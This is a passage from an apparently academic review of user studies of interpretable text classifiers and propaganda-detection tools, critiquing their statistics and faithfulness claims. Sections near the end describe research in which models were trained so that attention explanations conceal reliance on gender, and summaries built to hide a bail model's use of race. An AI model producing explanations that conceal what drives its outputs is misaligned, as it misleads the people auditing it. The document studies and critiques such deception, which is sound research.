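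The scores are also uncertain because those for a model that is always right and one that is always wrong each depend on only ten sentences. One unusually obvious piece of loaded language, or one sentence that most readers would dispute, moves a score by several points however many people answer. The study also tested only four propaganda techniques. Das and colleagues say that these cover most of the examples in the test set, but in Yu and colleagues' count, which assigns one technique to each sentence, they cover 459 of 1,040 propaganda sentences, or 44%. The study left out name-calling and repetition, the second and third most common techniques in that count.

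In their conclusion, Das and colleagues call the study a pilot and say that the explanations can improve people's annotations "provided sufficient model accuracy", which is a fair description. A larger study could follow the same design with perhaps 200 sentences, report the unaided score for each outcome, and add a condition that shows the prediction without any examples. No one in the existing study saw the prediction by itself, so we can't tell whether the examples made people more or less likely to follow a wrong prediction.

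### Explanations written by language models

Readers who are shown examples still have to work out what makes a sentence manipulative. A language model can point to the manipulative phrase and explain the technique, and several research teams have built tools that do this. The teams mostly measure something other than accuracy, so their results are hard to compare with those for ProtoTEx.

*Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2024) presents ClarifAI, a tool that uses language models to detect propaganda in news articles and explain it with background information. The tool is designed to encourage slow, deliberate thinking, which Daniel Kahneman distinguishes from fast, intuitive thinking. In an online experiment, it encouraged more critical reading, and Zavolokina and colleagues stress that the explanations contributed to this.

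Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same researchers, then tested whether the benefit lasts. For *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, they built a browser extension that sends selected text to GPT-4o. The extension highlights passages that use any of 14 propaganda techniques, explains them, and can add factual context from a web search that excludes questionable sites. They based it on inoculation theory, the idea that people exposed to a weakened form of manipulation will resist the real thing later.

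They recruited native English speakers without a background in media or political studies on Prolific and randomly assigned them to five groups. The three groups given the tool read one article with it and then a second without it. The other two groups read only the second article. After each article, participants filled in questionnaires about how critically they had been thinking. The fourth column of the table gives effects in standard deviations, converted from the published test statistics, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

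| Group | People | People a week later | Critical thinking with the tool, compared with no intervention | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100 | 82 | – | – |
| Overview of the 14 techniques | 103 | 86 | Did not use the tool | – |
| Tool with explanations | 102 | 81 | +0.33 | .020 |
| Tool with context | 101 | 87 | +0.28 | .048 |
| Tool with both | 100 | 88 | +0.52 | < .001 |

Participants with the tool reported more critical thinking. On the second article, which everyone read without help, the groups did not differ significantly, and scores fell among those who had just used the tool (p < .001 in each group). A week later, 424 of the 506 participants read a third article without help, and the groups again showed no consistent difference. Hoferer and colleagues conclude that participants relied on the tool and did not learn to think critically without it.

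The differences in scores could come from the articles rather than the tool. Everyone who used the tool used it on the first article, while the comparison group read the second. If the first article provoked more suspicion, it would have raised the scores of all three tool groups, and their scores would have fallen on the second article, as they did. Hoferer and colleagues matched the articles for length and reading level but, as far as they report, not for how critically people read them without the tool. Having another group read the first article without the tool would have shown whether the article or the tool raised the scores. Hoferer and colleagues also acknowledge that using the tool required more engagement with the article, which could have increased critical thinking by itself.

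The null result after a week is reasonably informative because, with 81 to 88 people per group, the study would probably have detected a lasting effect of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. The immediate effect of the full tool was 0.52, so the benefit probably didn't persist at full strength, though an effect half that size could have gone undetected. One of the ten comparisons after a week was significant, favoring people who had received context without explanations (p = .033). If no group had a lasting effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

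Like Das and colleagues, Hoferer and colleagues tested whether people can pick out propaganda. Participants judged whether specific statements were propagandistic, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, though people who had used the tool reported being more aware of propaganda. DIZH, the Zurich universities' digitalisation initiative, which helped fund the research, writes on its project page that users with the tool "were better able to identify and understand propaganda". The accuracy results in the 2025 study do not support the claim that they were better able to identify it.

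### Training instead of assistance

Das and colleagues write, in the caption to their illustration of ProtoTEx, that seeing similar examples helps users build an intuition for the language of propaganda. They did not test whether this intuition carries over to sentences shown without examples, since every participant who saw examples saw them beside the sentence in question. A direct test would show people explanations for some sentences and then have them judge others without explanations.

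Some evidence suggests that training can work when it tells people what to look for. In *Detecting Persuasion Techniques in Online Propaganda*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed people manipulative text marked by an AI system, with guidance on how to recognise and analyse similar cases. Participants became better at identifying propaganda and its techniques, although the improvement varied by technique. Whether they were told that the marks came from experts or from AI made no difference to their performance. Training like this asks people to study the cases, while ProtoTEx's participants answered a question with the cases beside it and could take a shortcut.

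Xiao and colleagues also asked how people reach their judgments. Some considered the content, some the author's intention as they understood it, and some their own ideology on the topic. Da San Martino and colleagues had similar trouble with annotators who overlooked propaganda that matched their beliefs. Displaying examples does not correct for this, since a reader who thinks an investigation really is a witch hunt will not see why a sentence that calls it one belongs in the explanation. The language models that detect propaganda also have political biases, which Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2025) address in *Biased by design*. Based on a qualitative user study, they recommend that tools make readers aware of these biases, let them choose settings, and introduce opposing perspectives gradually.

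### When several people follow the same suggestion

Machine suggestions might also help professionals annotate propaganda faster. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), language models marked and labeled suspicious passages in social-media posts, and human annotators then chose an overall label for each post. The annotators agreed with each other more often and needed less time.

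Trained annotators' agreement on this task started at around 0.3, so higher agreement would be welcome, but it can rise without any gain in accuracy. The ProtoTEx figures illustrate this if we assume that every sentence is equally hard and nobody answers "no idea". Two unaided participants who are each right 59% of the time will give the same answer on 52% of the sentences. Two participants who see the same prediction and examples will agree on 73% of the sentences that the model got right and 62% of those it got wrong, or 67% on average when the model is right half the time. Agreement rises by 15 points, while accuracy falls from 59% to 55%. To find out whether the suggestions improve the labels, researchers have to compare those labels with ones from experts who never saw the suggestions.

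The quality of the suggestions therefore matters as much for written explanations as for prototypes, and automatic detection of specific techniques remains difficult. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested several language models on six techniques in news articles, and none beat an older, specially trained classifier. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, asked models to find the exact passages and name the technique. On the standard news corpus, a language model they trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.235, averaged over the techniques, with partial credit for overlapping passages. The models they prompted without such training scored no higher. The study used relatively small models, including GPT-4o-mini, so the strongest current ones may do better. Finding exact passages is also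 much harder than ProtoTEx's yes-or-no task.

Afroz and colleagues have their model write its reasoning before it marks the passages, because they consider explanations written after the verdict untrustworthy. They evaluate the method by its detection scores, as Yu and colleagues do for their interpretable detector, and do not test it with readers. Hoferer and colleagues test readers but do not separate the passages that GPT-4o annotated correctly from those it did not. Among these studies, only Das and colleagues report how an explanation that supports a wrong answer affects people's judgment.

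## Ratings of clarity, preference and trust

Das and colleagues measured how far participants followed ProtoTEx by looking at the participants' answers. Other researchers instead ask participants to rate explanations or pick the one they like best. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded, and researchers often report the answer to a narrow question as if it settled a broader one.

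### Four questions that sound alike

In the ProtoryNet survey, Hong and colleagues asked participants how easy it was to choose a matching prototype. Hase and Bansal asked whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". In *SelfExplain*, Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) presented a sentiment classifier that explains its predictions with short phrases. They asked judges which of several explanations was most understandable and how much trust each one instilled.

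| Question | Answer format | What can raise the score without better understanding |
|---|---|---|
| How easy was it to choose a prototype? (Hong and colleagues) | 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy) | Wrong options that are obviously wrong; short texts |
| Does the explanation show why? (Hase and Bansal) | 1 to 7 | Reasons that the reader would have given anyway |
| Which explanation is more understandable? (Rajagopal and colleagues) | A choice between methods | Weak competitors |
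| How much trust does it instil? (Rajagopal and colleagues) | 1 to 5 | A prediction that the reader already agrees with |

For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", the closest ProSeNet prototype is "good food but worst service". A reader could find this prototype easy to pick out from two random ones, accept it as the reason for the negative label, prefer it to a list of weighted words, and trust the prediction, all without knowing that dozens of other prototypes also affect the score.

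### Hase and Bansal's ratings

Hase and Bansal collected ratings whenever participants saw explanations. They told participants to give a high score if the explanation showed the model's reasons, whether or not the prediction was correct. The table gives the average ratings, with 95% intervals calculated from the published margins of error.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 (3.3 to 6.3) | 5.36 (4.7 to 6.0) |
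| Composite | 4.47 (3.9 to 5.1) | 5.10 (4.1 to 6.1) |
| Prototype | 4.45 (3.4 to 5.5) | 4.20 (3.4 to 5.0) |
| Anchor | 3.86 (3.3 to 4.5) | 4.99 (4.3 to 5.7) |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 (3.3 to 4.5) | 4.61 (3.5 to 5.8) |

The middle of the scale is 4, so the interval for prototypes on film reviews runs from slightly unfavorable to clearly favorable. Chance could easily produce any of the differences between methods on film reviews. On the income data, prototypes had the lowest average, and the gap of 1.16 between them and LIME is just large enough to be significant by itself. But five methods and two kinds of data give 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average.

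The intervals are wide even though the prototype group gave 191 ratings on film reviews. The margin of error would have been about 0.3 points if those ratings had been independent, but the published margin is 1.02, so they carry about as much information as 16 independent ratings. Only a few people rated each method, and some people give high scores to everything while others rarely go above 4. Nobody rated two methods on film reviews. Asking each person to rate several methods on the same reviews would have cancelled out most of these differences.

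Ratings of prototypes also varied more than ratings of any other method, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points on film reviews. Some of that variation may come from differences between the prototypes. The "perfectly acceptable widget" prototype was a sensible match, while the one about a first-time director puzzled even the researchers. The average rating of 4.45 combines both kinds, so a designer would learn more from a list of the lowest-rated prototypes.

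Participants gave somewhat higher ratings when the model was right, with averages of 4.44 against 4.12 on film reviews and 5.09 against 4.64 on the income data. Hase and Bansal report that neither difference is significant and conclude that people rated the quality of the explanation, as instructed. The lack of significance is doubtful for the income data, where the published margin on each average is 0.27. With margins of that size, a difference of about 0.38 would normally be significant, and the measured difference is 0.45. Some participants may have marked an explanation down because they disagreed with the prediction.

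### Whether ratings track understanding

Hase and Bansal used the counterfactual test to check the ratings. In its second round, participants made a prediction and rated each explanation. If people can tell which explanations help them, they should predict correctly more often after seeing explanations they rate highly.

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a correct prediction changed with the rating. For film reviews, with 640 pairs of a rating and a prediction, the interval for the change in correct predictions from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. For the income data, with 515 pairs, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. Both intervals include zero, so the study found no evidence that ratings predict understanding.

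Hase and Bansal point out that their results are not evidence that ratings and accuracy are unrelated. The film-review data are consistent with a true effect of 5 points per step on the rating scale, which would add up to about 20 points between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6 and make ratings a very useful guide. The data are also consistent with an effect of −2.5 points per step, in which case people would be about 10 points less accurate after explanations they rated 6 than after those they rated 2. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 16 times as much data.

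Because people use rating scales differently, the researchers also compared each rating with the same person's average. On film reviews, a rating one standard deviation above a person's average was associated with a change between −3.9 and +12.2 points. The middle of that interval is about 4 points, a little less than the average gain from seeing explanations in this test.

A positive link between ratings and accuracy would still have been hard to interpret. A plainly worded review makes the explanation easier to follow and the model's output easier to predict, so ratings and accuracy could rise together even if the explanations were useless. Participants had already answered the same items without explanations, so a better test would have been to check whether wrong answers became right more often after highly rated explanations than after poorly rated ones.

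The averages for the five methods are also inconclusive. Methods with higher ratings tended to improve accuracy more, with a correlation of about 0.5 on each kind of data, but with only five methods, a correlation that large would arise by chance about four times in ten. The Composite method had the second-highest ratings on both kinds of data, yet it improved accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points, the least of the five.

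### How easy the choice felt

Hong and colleagues report that participants found it easier to choose prototypes for ProtoryNet than for ProSeNet, and that the improvement was more significant for technical participants. They give the averages only in a bar chart. A more significant improvement isn't necessarily a larger one, because there were 69 technical participants and 42 others. If both groups had reported the same improvement, and the smaller group's result had been borderline (p ≈ 0.05), the larger group's would have been p ≈ 0.01.

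Participants chose a prototype without learning which one the model had chosen, so a rating of 5 (very easy) doesn't show that they agreed with the model. Someone who confidently picked the wrong sentence, or who saw at once that "None of the above" was right, could truthfully give that rating. It also doesn't show that the person understood how the model got from the prototypes to a label, since the matching questions didn't involve labels.

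The ratings reflect the reader's effort, which matters because people stop reading explanations that tire them. ProtoryNet's questions involved much shorter texts, so it is unsurprising that participants found them easier. But the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people find ProtoryNet "more intuitive and easier to understand", whereas the survey asked how easy it was to choose a sentence.

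### Phrases from the training data

Of the models for which researchers have collected ratings of trust, SelfExplain is the most similar to prototype classifiers, though it has no fixed set of prototypes. For each film review, it shows the phrases in the review that contributed most to the prediction, along with the phrases from the training data whose vectors are most similar to the review's. For example, it labels a review positive that calls a film corny and predictable but heart-warming, and shows the training phrases "successfully blended satire" and "spell binding fun".

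Rajagopal and colleagues had 14 graduate students in computer science judge explanations of 50 film-review excerpts. The students compared SelfExplain with saliency detection, which highlights influential words, and with influence functions, which estimate which training examples affected a prediction most. The researchers removed the methods' names and shuffled the order. The students answered three questions:

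- For adequacy, they judged whether an explanation adequately justified the prediction. SelfExplain had a gain of 32%.
- For understandability, they selected the explanation they found easier to understand. SelfExplain beat the best alternative by 29%.
- For trust, they rated each explanation from 1 to 5. SelfExplain had the highest average, which appears only in a chart.

The paper doesn't specify whether the two gains are percentage points or relative increases, and it reports no significance tests for them. The ratings also seem to cover SelfExplain's two kinds of phrase together, so we can't tell how much the judges valued the phrases from the training data, the part that resembles a prototype explanation. In the paper's sample output, the training phrases given for the review "very bad" include "held my interest" and "intriguing, observant", which few judges would accept as reasons for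 a negative label.

The trust ratings also cover few wrong predictions. This version of SelfExplain classifies about 94.5% of these reviews correctly, so a random sample of 50 would include about three. The judges were rating their trust in a model that was nearly always right, on reviews whose sentiment they could see for themselves. If its explanations had looked just as convincing next to wrong predictions, the average rating would have been almost the same. Separate averages for right and wrong predictions would have shown whether trust fell when the model was wrong, but they would have required many more wrong predictions.

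In a small additional test, three judges predicted the model's output for 16 reviews, half of which the model had got wrong. Their accuracy rose by 22% with explanations. Each explanation was for the review being judged, so the tone of the displayed phrases could have revealed the model's output.

### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is what people report when researchers ask whether they trust a system. Reliance is adopting the system's answer when it differs from one's own. Someone may rate a classifier 2 out of 5 for trust and still copy its label because reading carefully is tiring, and someone else may rate it 5 and never change an answer.

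Relying on a classifier helps only when the classifier is right. Suppose that people disagree with the classifier on 30 of 100 reviews, and that the classifier is right on 20 of those and wrong on 10. With one explanation, they switch to the classifier's answer on half of each group, correcting 10 answers and spoiling 5. With another, they switch on 14 of the 20 and 1 of the 10, correcting 14 and spoiling 1. They switch 15 times in both cases and might well report the same trust, but the net gain is 5 correct answers with the first explanation and 13 with the second.

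To measure how much people copy a model's predictions, researchers need to record people's own answers before showing the prediction, then count how often they switch, separately for right and wrong predictions. Among studies of text prototype classifiers, the ProtoTEx experiment comes closest to this, but it compared different groups of answers, so it allows only an estimate of copying.

Xie and colleagues expect proto-lm to "promote transparency and trust", and they cite earlier work for the idea that people have more confidence in interpretable models. Their study did not ask about trust, but one result concerns reliance on the model. Workers classified texts a little less accurately when they saw the model's prediction along with its prototypes than when they saw the prototypes alone. The researchers think this happened because workers copied the model's mistakes.

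This is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. Copying predictions would bring workers' scores closer to that accuracy, which was about 97% on film reviews and 95% on the study's other task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Scores would fall only if workers did better than the model on their own, or if they copied mainly its wrong predictions. Each condition used 50 texts per task, and the model probably got only two or three of them wrong. The small drop may be due to chance.

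*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether opinions can replace measurements of performance. Participants' ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI system's help. The results of proxy tasks, in which people used an explanation to predict the system's decision, did not predict this either, so a good score on a simulation test in a prototype study doesn't guarantee better decisions. More recently, Hoferer and colleagues' browser extension raised people's reported awareness of propaganda but not their accuracy.

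### Claims of interpretability without participants

Several recent papers on text prototypes claim that people will understand their explanations and support the claim with the researchers' own reading of examples. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) presents ProtoLens, which matches short passages of a review to prototypes. One of its four research questions concerns the quality of the model's interpretations. The paper answers it with five prototypes from a film-review model and two worked examples, and claims that users can easily relate the prototypes to concepts they know.

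One ProtoLens example shows why readers' opinions would be useful. The model matches the passage "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype illustrated by three sentences. In two of them, the writers say they forced themselves to keep watching, and in the third, someone stopped halfway through. The paper reasonably interprets the match as shared frustration, but a participant might notice that one writer finished the film and another did not, and call it a poor match.

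*Learning to Explain*, which trains a prototype model to imitate a large language model, claims that sentence-level prototypes significantly improve human comprehension compared with explanations based on single words. None of its five research questions involves participants, and its evidence comes from automated measures, most of which record how predictions change when a program removes or keeps the sentences an explanation ranks as important. The experiments also don't compare sentences with words, because the researchers converted the word-based methods to sentence scores to make the comparison fair. The automated results may be good evidence about the model, but they don't measure which explanations readers find easier to understand.

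In *GAProtoNet*, Wen, Tan and Weber (2024) describe their classifier's explanations as high in quality, based on a case study and a visualization of its prototype clusters. Attention scores determine how much each prototype contributes. Readers would have to understand those scores as well as the texts, and the case study can't show whether they do.

*Prototype Language Models* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4 to name and describe each prototype and then sort the prototypes into categories. The paper accurately presents these labels as only a convenience for browsing. A fluent name could make a prototype seem more coherent than it is, so ratings of the names would not measure how well people understood the prototypes.

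A language model could also rate the explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compared a language-model judge's preferences with a human annotator's on 100 pairs of labels. The two agreed on 64 pairs and had opposite preferences on only 3. In most of the other 33, one of them presumably saw a difference where the other saw little or none. The paper calls this strong alignment, but the comparison used only one annotator, and the judge was scoring how well a predicted label matched an expected one. Rating how clear an explanation is to a lay reader is a different judgment, with no expected answer for comparison.

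### Ratings with something to compare against

A rating of 4.45 out of 7 means little without a comparison. Two recent studies outside text classification have designs that would suit prototypes. *ProtoSSL* (2026) presents a prototype method for heart recordings (ECGs). In a blinded study, seven final-year medical students judged separately whether a prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the patient's recording. The paper concludes that models that classify better don't necessarily have the prototypes people prefer.

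The two questions would often have different answers for reviews. The ProtoryNet prototype "I love this place" is an excellent example of a positive sentence but a vague match for a sentence that praises a restaurant's crabcakes. A single question about clarity would not show a designer whether the example or the match was poor. A poor example needs a new prototype, while a poor match may need a better encoder.

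*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) used the other design to test whether a language model's names for concepts suited the words associated with them. Nine annotators first read the words for a concept and wrote a name for it. In the second phase, eight annotators rated five candidate names for each concept: one from the language model, two from the annotators, and two decoys taken from neighboring concepts. They didn't know where any name came from, the order was random, and nobody rated a name they had written. This produced 1,025 ratings of names for 34 concepts.

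To evaluate a prototype classifier, a study could show each rater a review with four older reviews in random order: the model's closest prototype, one that another person chose as the best match, a random training text with the same label, and the closest prototype from a second classifier. Ratings of the human choice would show how high ratings can realistically go. The random text and the second classifier's prototype would serve as controls, as they do in the matching and prediction tests.

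## Whether good results with people show that an explanation is faithful

Ratings, like the other measures, come from people who cannot see how a model computes its answer. Das and colleagues instead base their claim of faithfulness on the architecture of ProtoTEx, so the weak results of their user study do not undermine that argument.

### The argument from the architecture

They write that explanations derived from the prototypes are "faithful by design", because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. The strongest version of the argument has three steps:

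1. The only thing the linear layer receives about a sentence is its 20 distances to the prototypes. With the layer's constant term fixed at zero, no information can reach the label by another route.
2. The layer multiplies the distances by its weights and adds them up, so anyone with the 20 distances and 40 weights can recompute the label exactly.
3. A list of those distances and weights is therefore part of the computation itself. Nobody has to guess at it from outside.

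Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can agree with a model on every input and still give the wrong reason. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value. The model's output depends only on the second feature, while the explanation uses only the first. The explanation always matches the model's output, so comparing outputs cannot reveal that it is wrong. If the second feature were a person's race and the first a zip code that tracked it perfectly, the explanation would hide discrimination.

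LIME and Anchor can give unfaithful explanations because each builds a second, simpler model to imitate the original. ProtoTEx has no second model, so it avoids this problem in the step where it computes a label from the input's distances to the prototypes.

### What it leaves open

Readers of an explanation see five training sentences, which stand in for five of the prototypes, but not the 20 distances and 40 weights.

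ProtoTEx does not use projection, so the sentence it displays for each prototype is only the closest training sentence. A training penalty pulls every prototype towards at least one training sentence, but training balances this penalty against other goals, so the two may not coincide. Printing the distance between them next to each example would at least show readers how far apart they are.

Readers don't see the other 15 prototypes, which can affect even the contributions of the five they do see. ProtoTEx rescales the distances before the linear layer uses them. If it rescales all of a sentence's distances together, as the name "instance normalisation" suggests, each rescaled distance depends on all the original distances. Take a small model with four prototypes at distances 1, 3, 3 and 3. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.73 for the closest and +0.58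 for the rest. If the fourth distance were 7, the closest prototype's rescaled distance would be −1.15, a third smaller in size, although its actual distance is the same. The second and third would move from +0.58 to −0.23, reversing the direction of their contributions. A reader who saw only the first three prototypes could not tell that the fourth had caused these changes.

Showing all 20 would solve this but make the explanation very long. The encoder is a harder problem. Any propaganda classifier can be turned into a prototype system by building an encoder that runs the classifier and outputs 1 for propaganda and 0 for anything else. One prototype is placed at 1 and another at 0, and each sentence gets the label of the closer one. The new system gives every sentence the same label as the original classifier. Every prediction depends on the prototypes, both are shown, and each exactly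 matches the encodings of real training sentences. But any sentence the classifier labels as propaganda could equally well be the example shown for that prototype, so the explanation gives a reader no information beyond the label.

ProtoTEx's prototypes attract different propaganda techniques, so its encoder must keep more information than the label, but we don't know what else it keeps. In the published sample, the sentence about a politician's scandal and its displayed examples all contain propaganda phrases, and the encoder may well have responded to those. The sentences are also all about scandals or investigations, so it may have responded to the subject. Readers can't tell which from the displayed examples, because the same examples could appear in either case.

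### Attention weights raised the same problem

Before prototypes, people trusted attention weights as explanations because the weights are part of the model's computation, just as ProtoTEx's distances are. Attention is a step in many language models that combines the vectors of the words in a text into a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1, and researchers have often read them as a record of which words mattered.

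Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose weights hid what the models relied on. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. The researchers removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue. Accuracy was 96.4% with gender words in the biographies and 93.8% without them. They then added a penalty during training:

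penalty = −λ × log(1 − share of attention on gender words)

The penalty is zero when gender words get no attention and grows as they get more. With an LSTM encoder, the share of attention on these words fell from 50.3% to 0.08% at λ = 0.1, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

The model could do this because an LSTM passes information between neighboring words before attention weighs them, so the vector for "practices" can include information about the "Ms. X" before it. In a related task, where models had to identify gender from pronouns, the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero after training. The LSTM model was still right more than 99% of the time, while the accuracy of a simpler model, whose word vectors cannot exchange information, fell to about 50%.

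A prototype classifier's encoder can also record anything about a sentence in the sentence's vector. Nobody trained ProtoTEx to hide its reasons, but the argument that its architecture makes its explanations faithful relies only on its predictions passing through a visible step. That doesn't guarantee that the step shows the reasons for the predictions.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed the highlighted words to three graduate students, who judged 50 predictions from each of three models and then rated each set of highlights.

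| Highlights | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Do the highlights capture what drives the predictions? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Trained to differ as much as possible from ordinary attention | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models were about 96% accurate and used gender. The students accepted the second, which avoided gender words but highlighted sensible ones such as "medicine". They rejected the third, which usually put nearly all of its attention on a single uninformative word. The students could recognise an explanation that looked silly, but they had no way to tell that a sensible one left out gender.

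With three raters, the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 is one person giving one point less. The study did not count how many of the 50 predictions would have changed with the gender words swapped, so the 66% cannot be treated as the correct answer. The study still shows that people saw no influence of gender in models that used it.

### Why scores from people cannot close the gaps

Suppose that participants did perfectly on each task in turn.

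In a matching test, a perfect score would mean that people and the encoder always picked the same prototype as closest. But people could pick it for its loaded language and the encoder for its subject. According to *ProtoSSL*, models that use projection rely on similarity to prototypes by construction, but whether people also see that similarity has to be measured for each model. The score measures plausibility, so a good result adds no evidence that the model relies on the similarity.

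When people judge texts themselves, they may become more accurate by copying the displayed prediction, which explains the gains in the ProtoTEx study well. They may also learn from the examples. People can learn about propaganda from reading five sentences of it, and they would learn just as much if the sentences came from a textbook and the model had never seen them.

Participants can predict a model's outputs correctly while being wrong about what those outputs depend on, so prediction can fail as a test of faithfulness even though it looks like a better one because people have to say something about the model. The explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof makes the same mistake. Suppose a classifier flags every sentence with an exclamation mark, and in a collection of news those sentences are also the ones with loaded language. A participant who sees displayed examples full of loaded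 language could conclude that the model reacts to it and still predict every output correctly.

Only a sentence that separates the two clues, such as a calm sentence with an exclamation mark, can reveal the mistake. Test sentences from the same collection include no such cases. Researchers can create them for counterfactual simulation by choosing edits for that purpose, but a program that swaps words at random, like the one Hase and Bansal used, would produce them only by chance. Even a well-chosen kind of edit rules out just one wrong reason. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a model's reasoning kept most of its benefit when the predictor used it to predict other models, so prediction can improve a great deal without any knowledge of the particular model.

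Diagnosis questions and ratings are still less direct evidence of how a model computes its predictions. In one diagnosis question about ProSeNet, the printed numbers were inconsistent with the prediction, and participants' scores could not have revealed this. Ratings did not even reliably predict which explanations helped people.

### People who approved of models they would have rejected

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how much harm a sensible-looking explanation can do. They first asked 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted the model to use were earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model of if-then rules that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail time and missed court dates. It classified 83.3%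 of the defendants in a test set correctly.

They also wrote three summaries of this model in the same if-then form. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one summary, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's outputs | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
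| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of nine to eleven people, with 1 of 11 approving the real rules and 8 of 9 approving Summary 3. That difference is statistically significant even in groups this small (p ≈ 0.001), but the difference between 70% and 88% is not. The students had read a warning that the summaries showed correlations, not causes. Six others used an interactive version that let them ask how the model treated people of different races and genders, and only one would have deployed the model.

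Summaries 1 and 3 predict the model's outputs nearly perfectly, so a student who used one for forward simulation would have scored extremely well. Lakkaraju and Bastani left race and gender out on purpose, but a display of five examples out of 20 could leave out something just as important by accident.

Explanations can also mislead when every fact in them is correct. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), the "model" predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. Each of 83 people recruited online saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each would pass.

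One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about the university that developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of the three most similar past candidates, with their real exam results. The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, against 69.5% in the other two, and more of its mistakes came from following the model (89.3% against 75.3%). It also trusted the model more than the first group did, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

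The three similar candidates are much like a prototype explanation. They were real cases that resembled the new one, and the model had not used them. The third group also saw the charts, so the study cannot show the effect of the cases alone. Accuracy statistics by themselves did not raise agreement, so the increase must have come from the charts, the cases or both.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested more directly whether people can identify what influenced a model. They used the step-by-step text that some language models write before answering, in this case for school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next part again. If the meaning of that part changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

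Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced what the model wrote. Participants also saw what the model would have written without that sentence. The other three options were ordinary sentences, and the researchers avoided trick ones. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each and were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best scored 48%, and people who took longer did no better.

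Taking the most popular answer to each question raised the score to 40%, or 20 questions out of 50. A crowd with no insight would do that well only about 1.4% of the time, so people did notice something. But on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared answer was wrong 60% of the time. Agreement between readers may therefore be weak evidence that an answer is correct, which is a problem for a matching test that uses the majority's choice as the answer key.

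These experiments tested attention, rule lists, dashboards and written reasoning, but not text prototypes. They show that people accept plausible explanations that omit or misidentify the cause of a model's output, and there is no obvious reason why prototypes would be an exception.

### Whether failed predictions count against an explanation

A defender of user studies can accept all this and reply that wrong predictions should still count against an explanation's faithfulness, even if correct ones do not prove it.

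For a person to predict correctly from an explanation alone, the explanation must be accurate and contain enough to determine the answer, and the person must understand and use it. A wrong prediction shows that at least one of these conditions failed, but it takes more work to find out which. The line about plenty of parking was the faithful explanation for the invented soup review, but it would fail a prediction test because most readers would dismiss it. A printout of ProtoTEx's 20 distances and 40 weights would also fail, because most people would learn nothing from it.

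Researchers can narrow down why predictions based on an explanation fail. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict another model's answers from its written explanations. They call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong, so the failure is less likely to be due to one poor predictor. They also found that a predictor that knew the explained model's most frequent answers would have scored much higher than the real predictors did, so the model's inconsistency accounts for only a minority of the failures.

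Mayne and colleagues also asked which input changes were associated with these failures. For each feature, they divided the rate of highly misleading explanations when the feature had changed by the rate when it had not. The same ratio would work for prototypes. Suppose participants see a classifier's prototypes for 100 restaurant reviews and predict its output for an edited version of each. All of them are wrong on the same 12 of the 40 edits that add or remove a mention of parking, and on the same 3 of the 60 other edits. The ratio is 30% to 5%, or 6, so the prototypes probably leave out something about how mentions of parking affect the classifier's output.

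Readers' wrong predictions are good evidence that an explanation leaves out a feature when they cluster around that feature. A low average score is much weaker evidence, and it is all the ProtoTEx prediction test provides. The score may be low because the examples were uninformative or because readers didn't notice the features the encoder used.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Another reply is that faithfulness is the wrong goal. People use explanations to help them with tasks, and if prototypes help them do those tasks better, it hardly matters whether the examples reflect how the model made its prediction.

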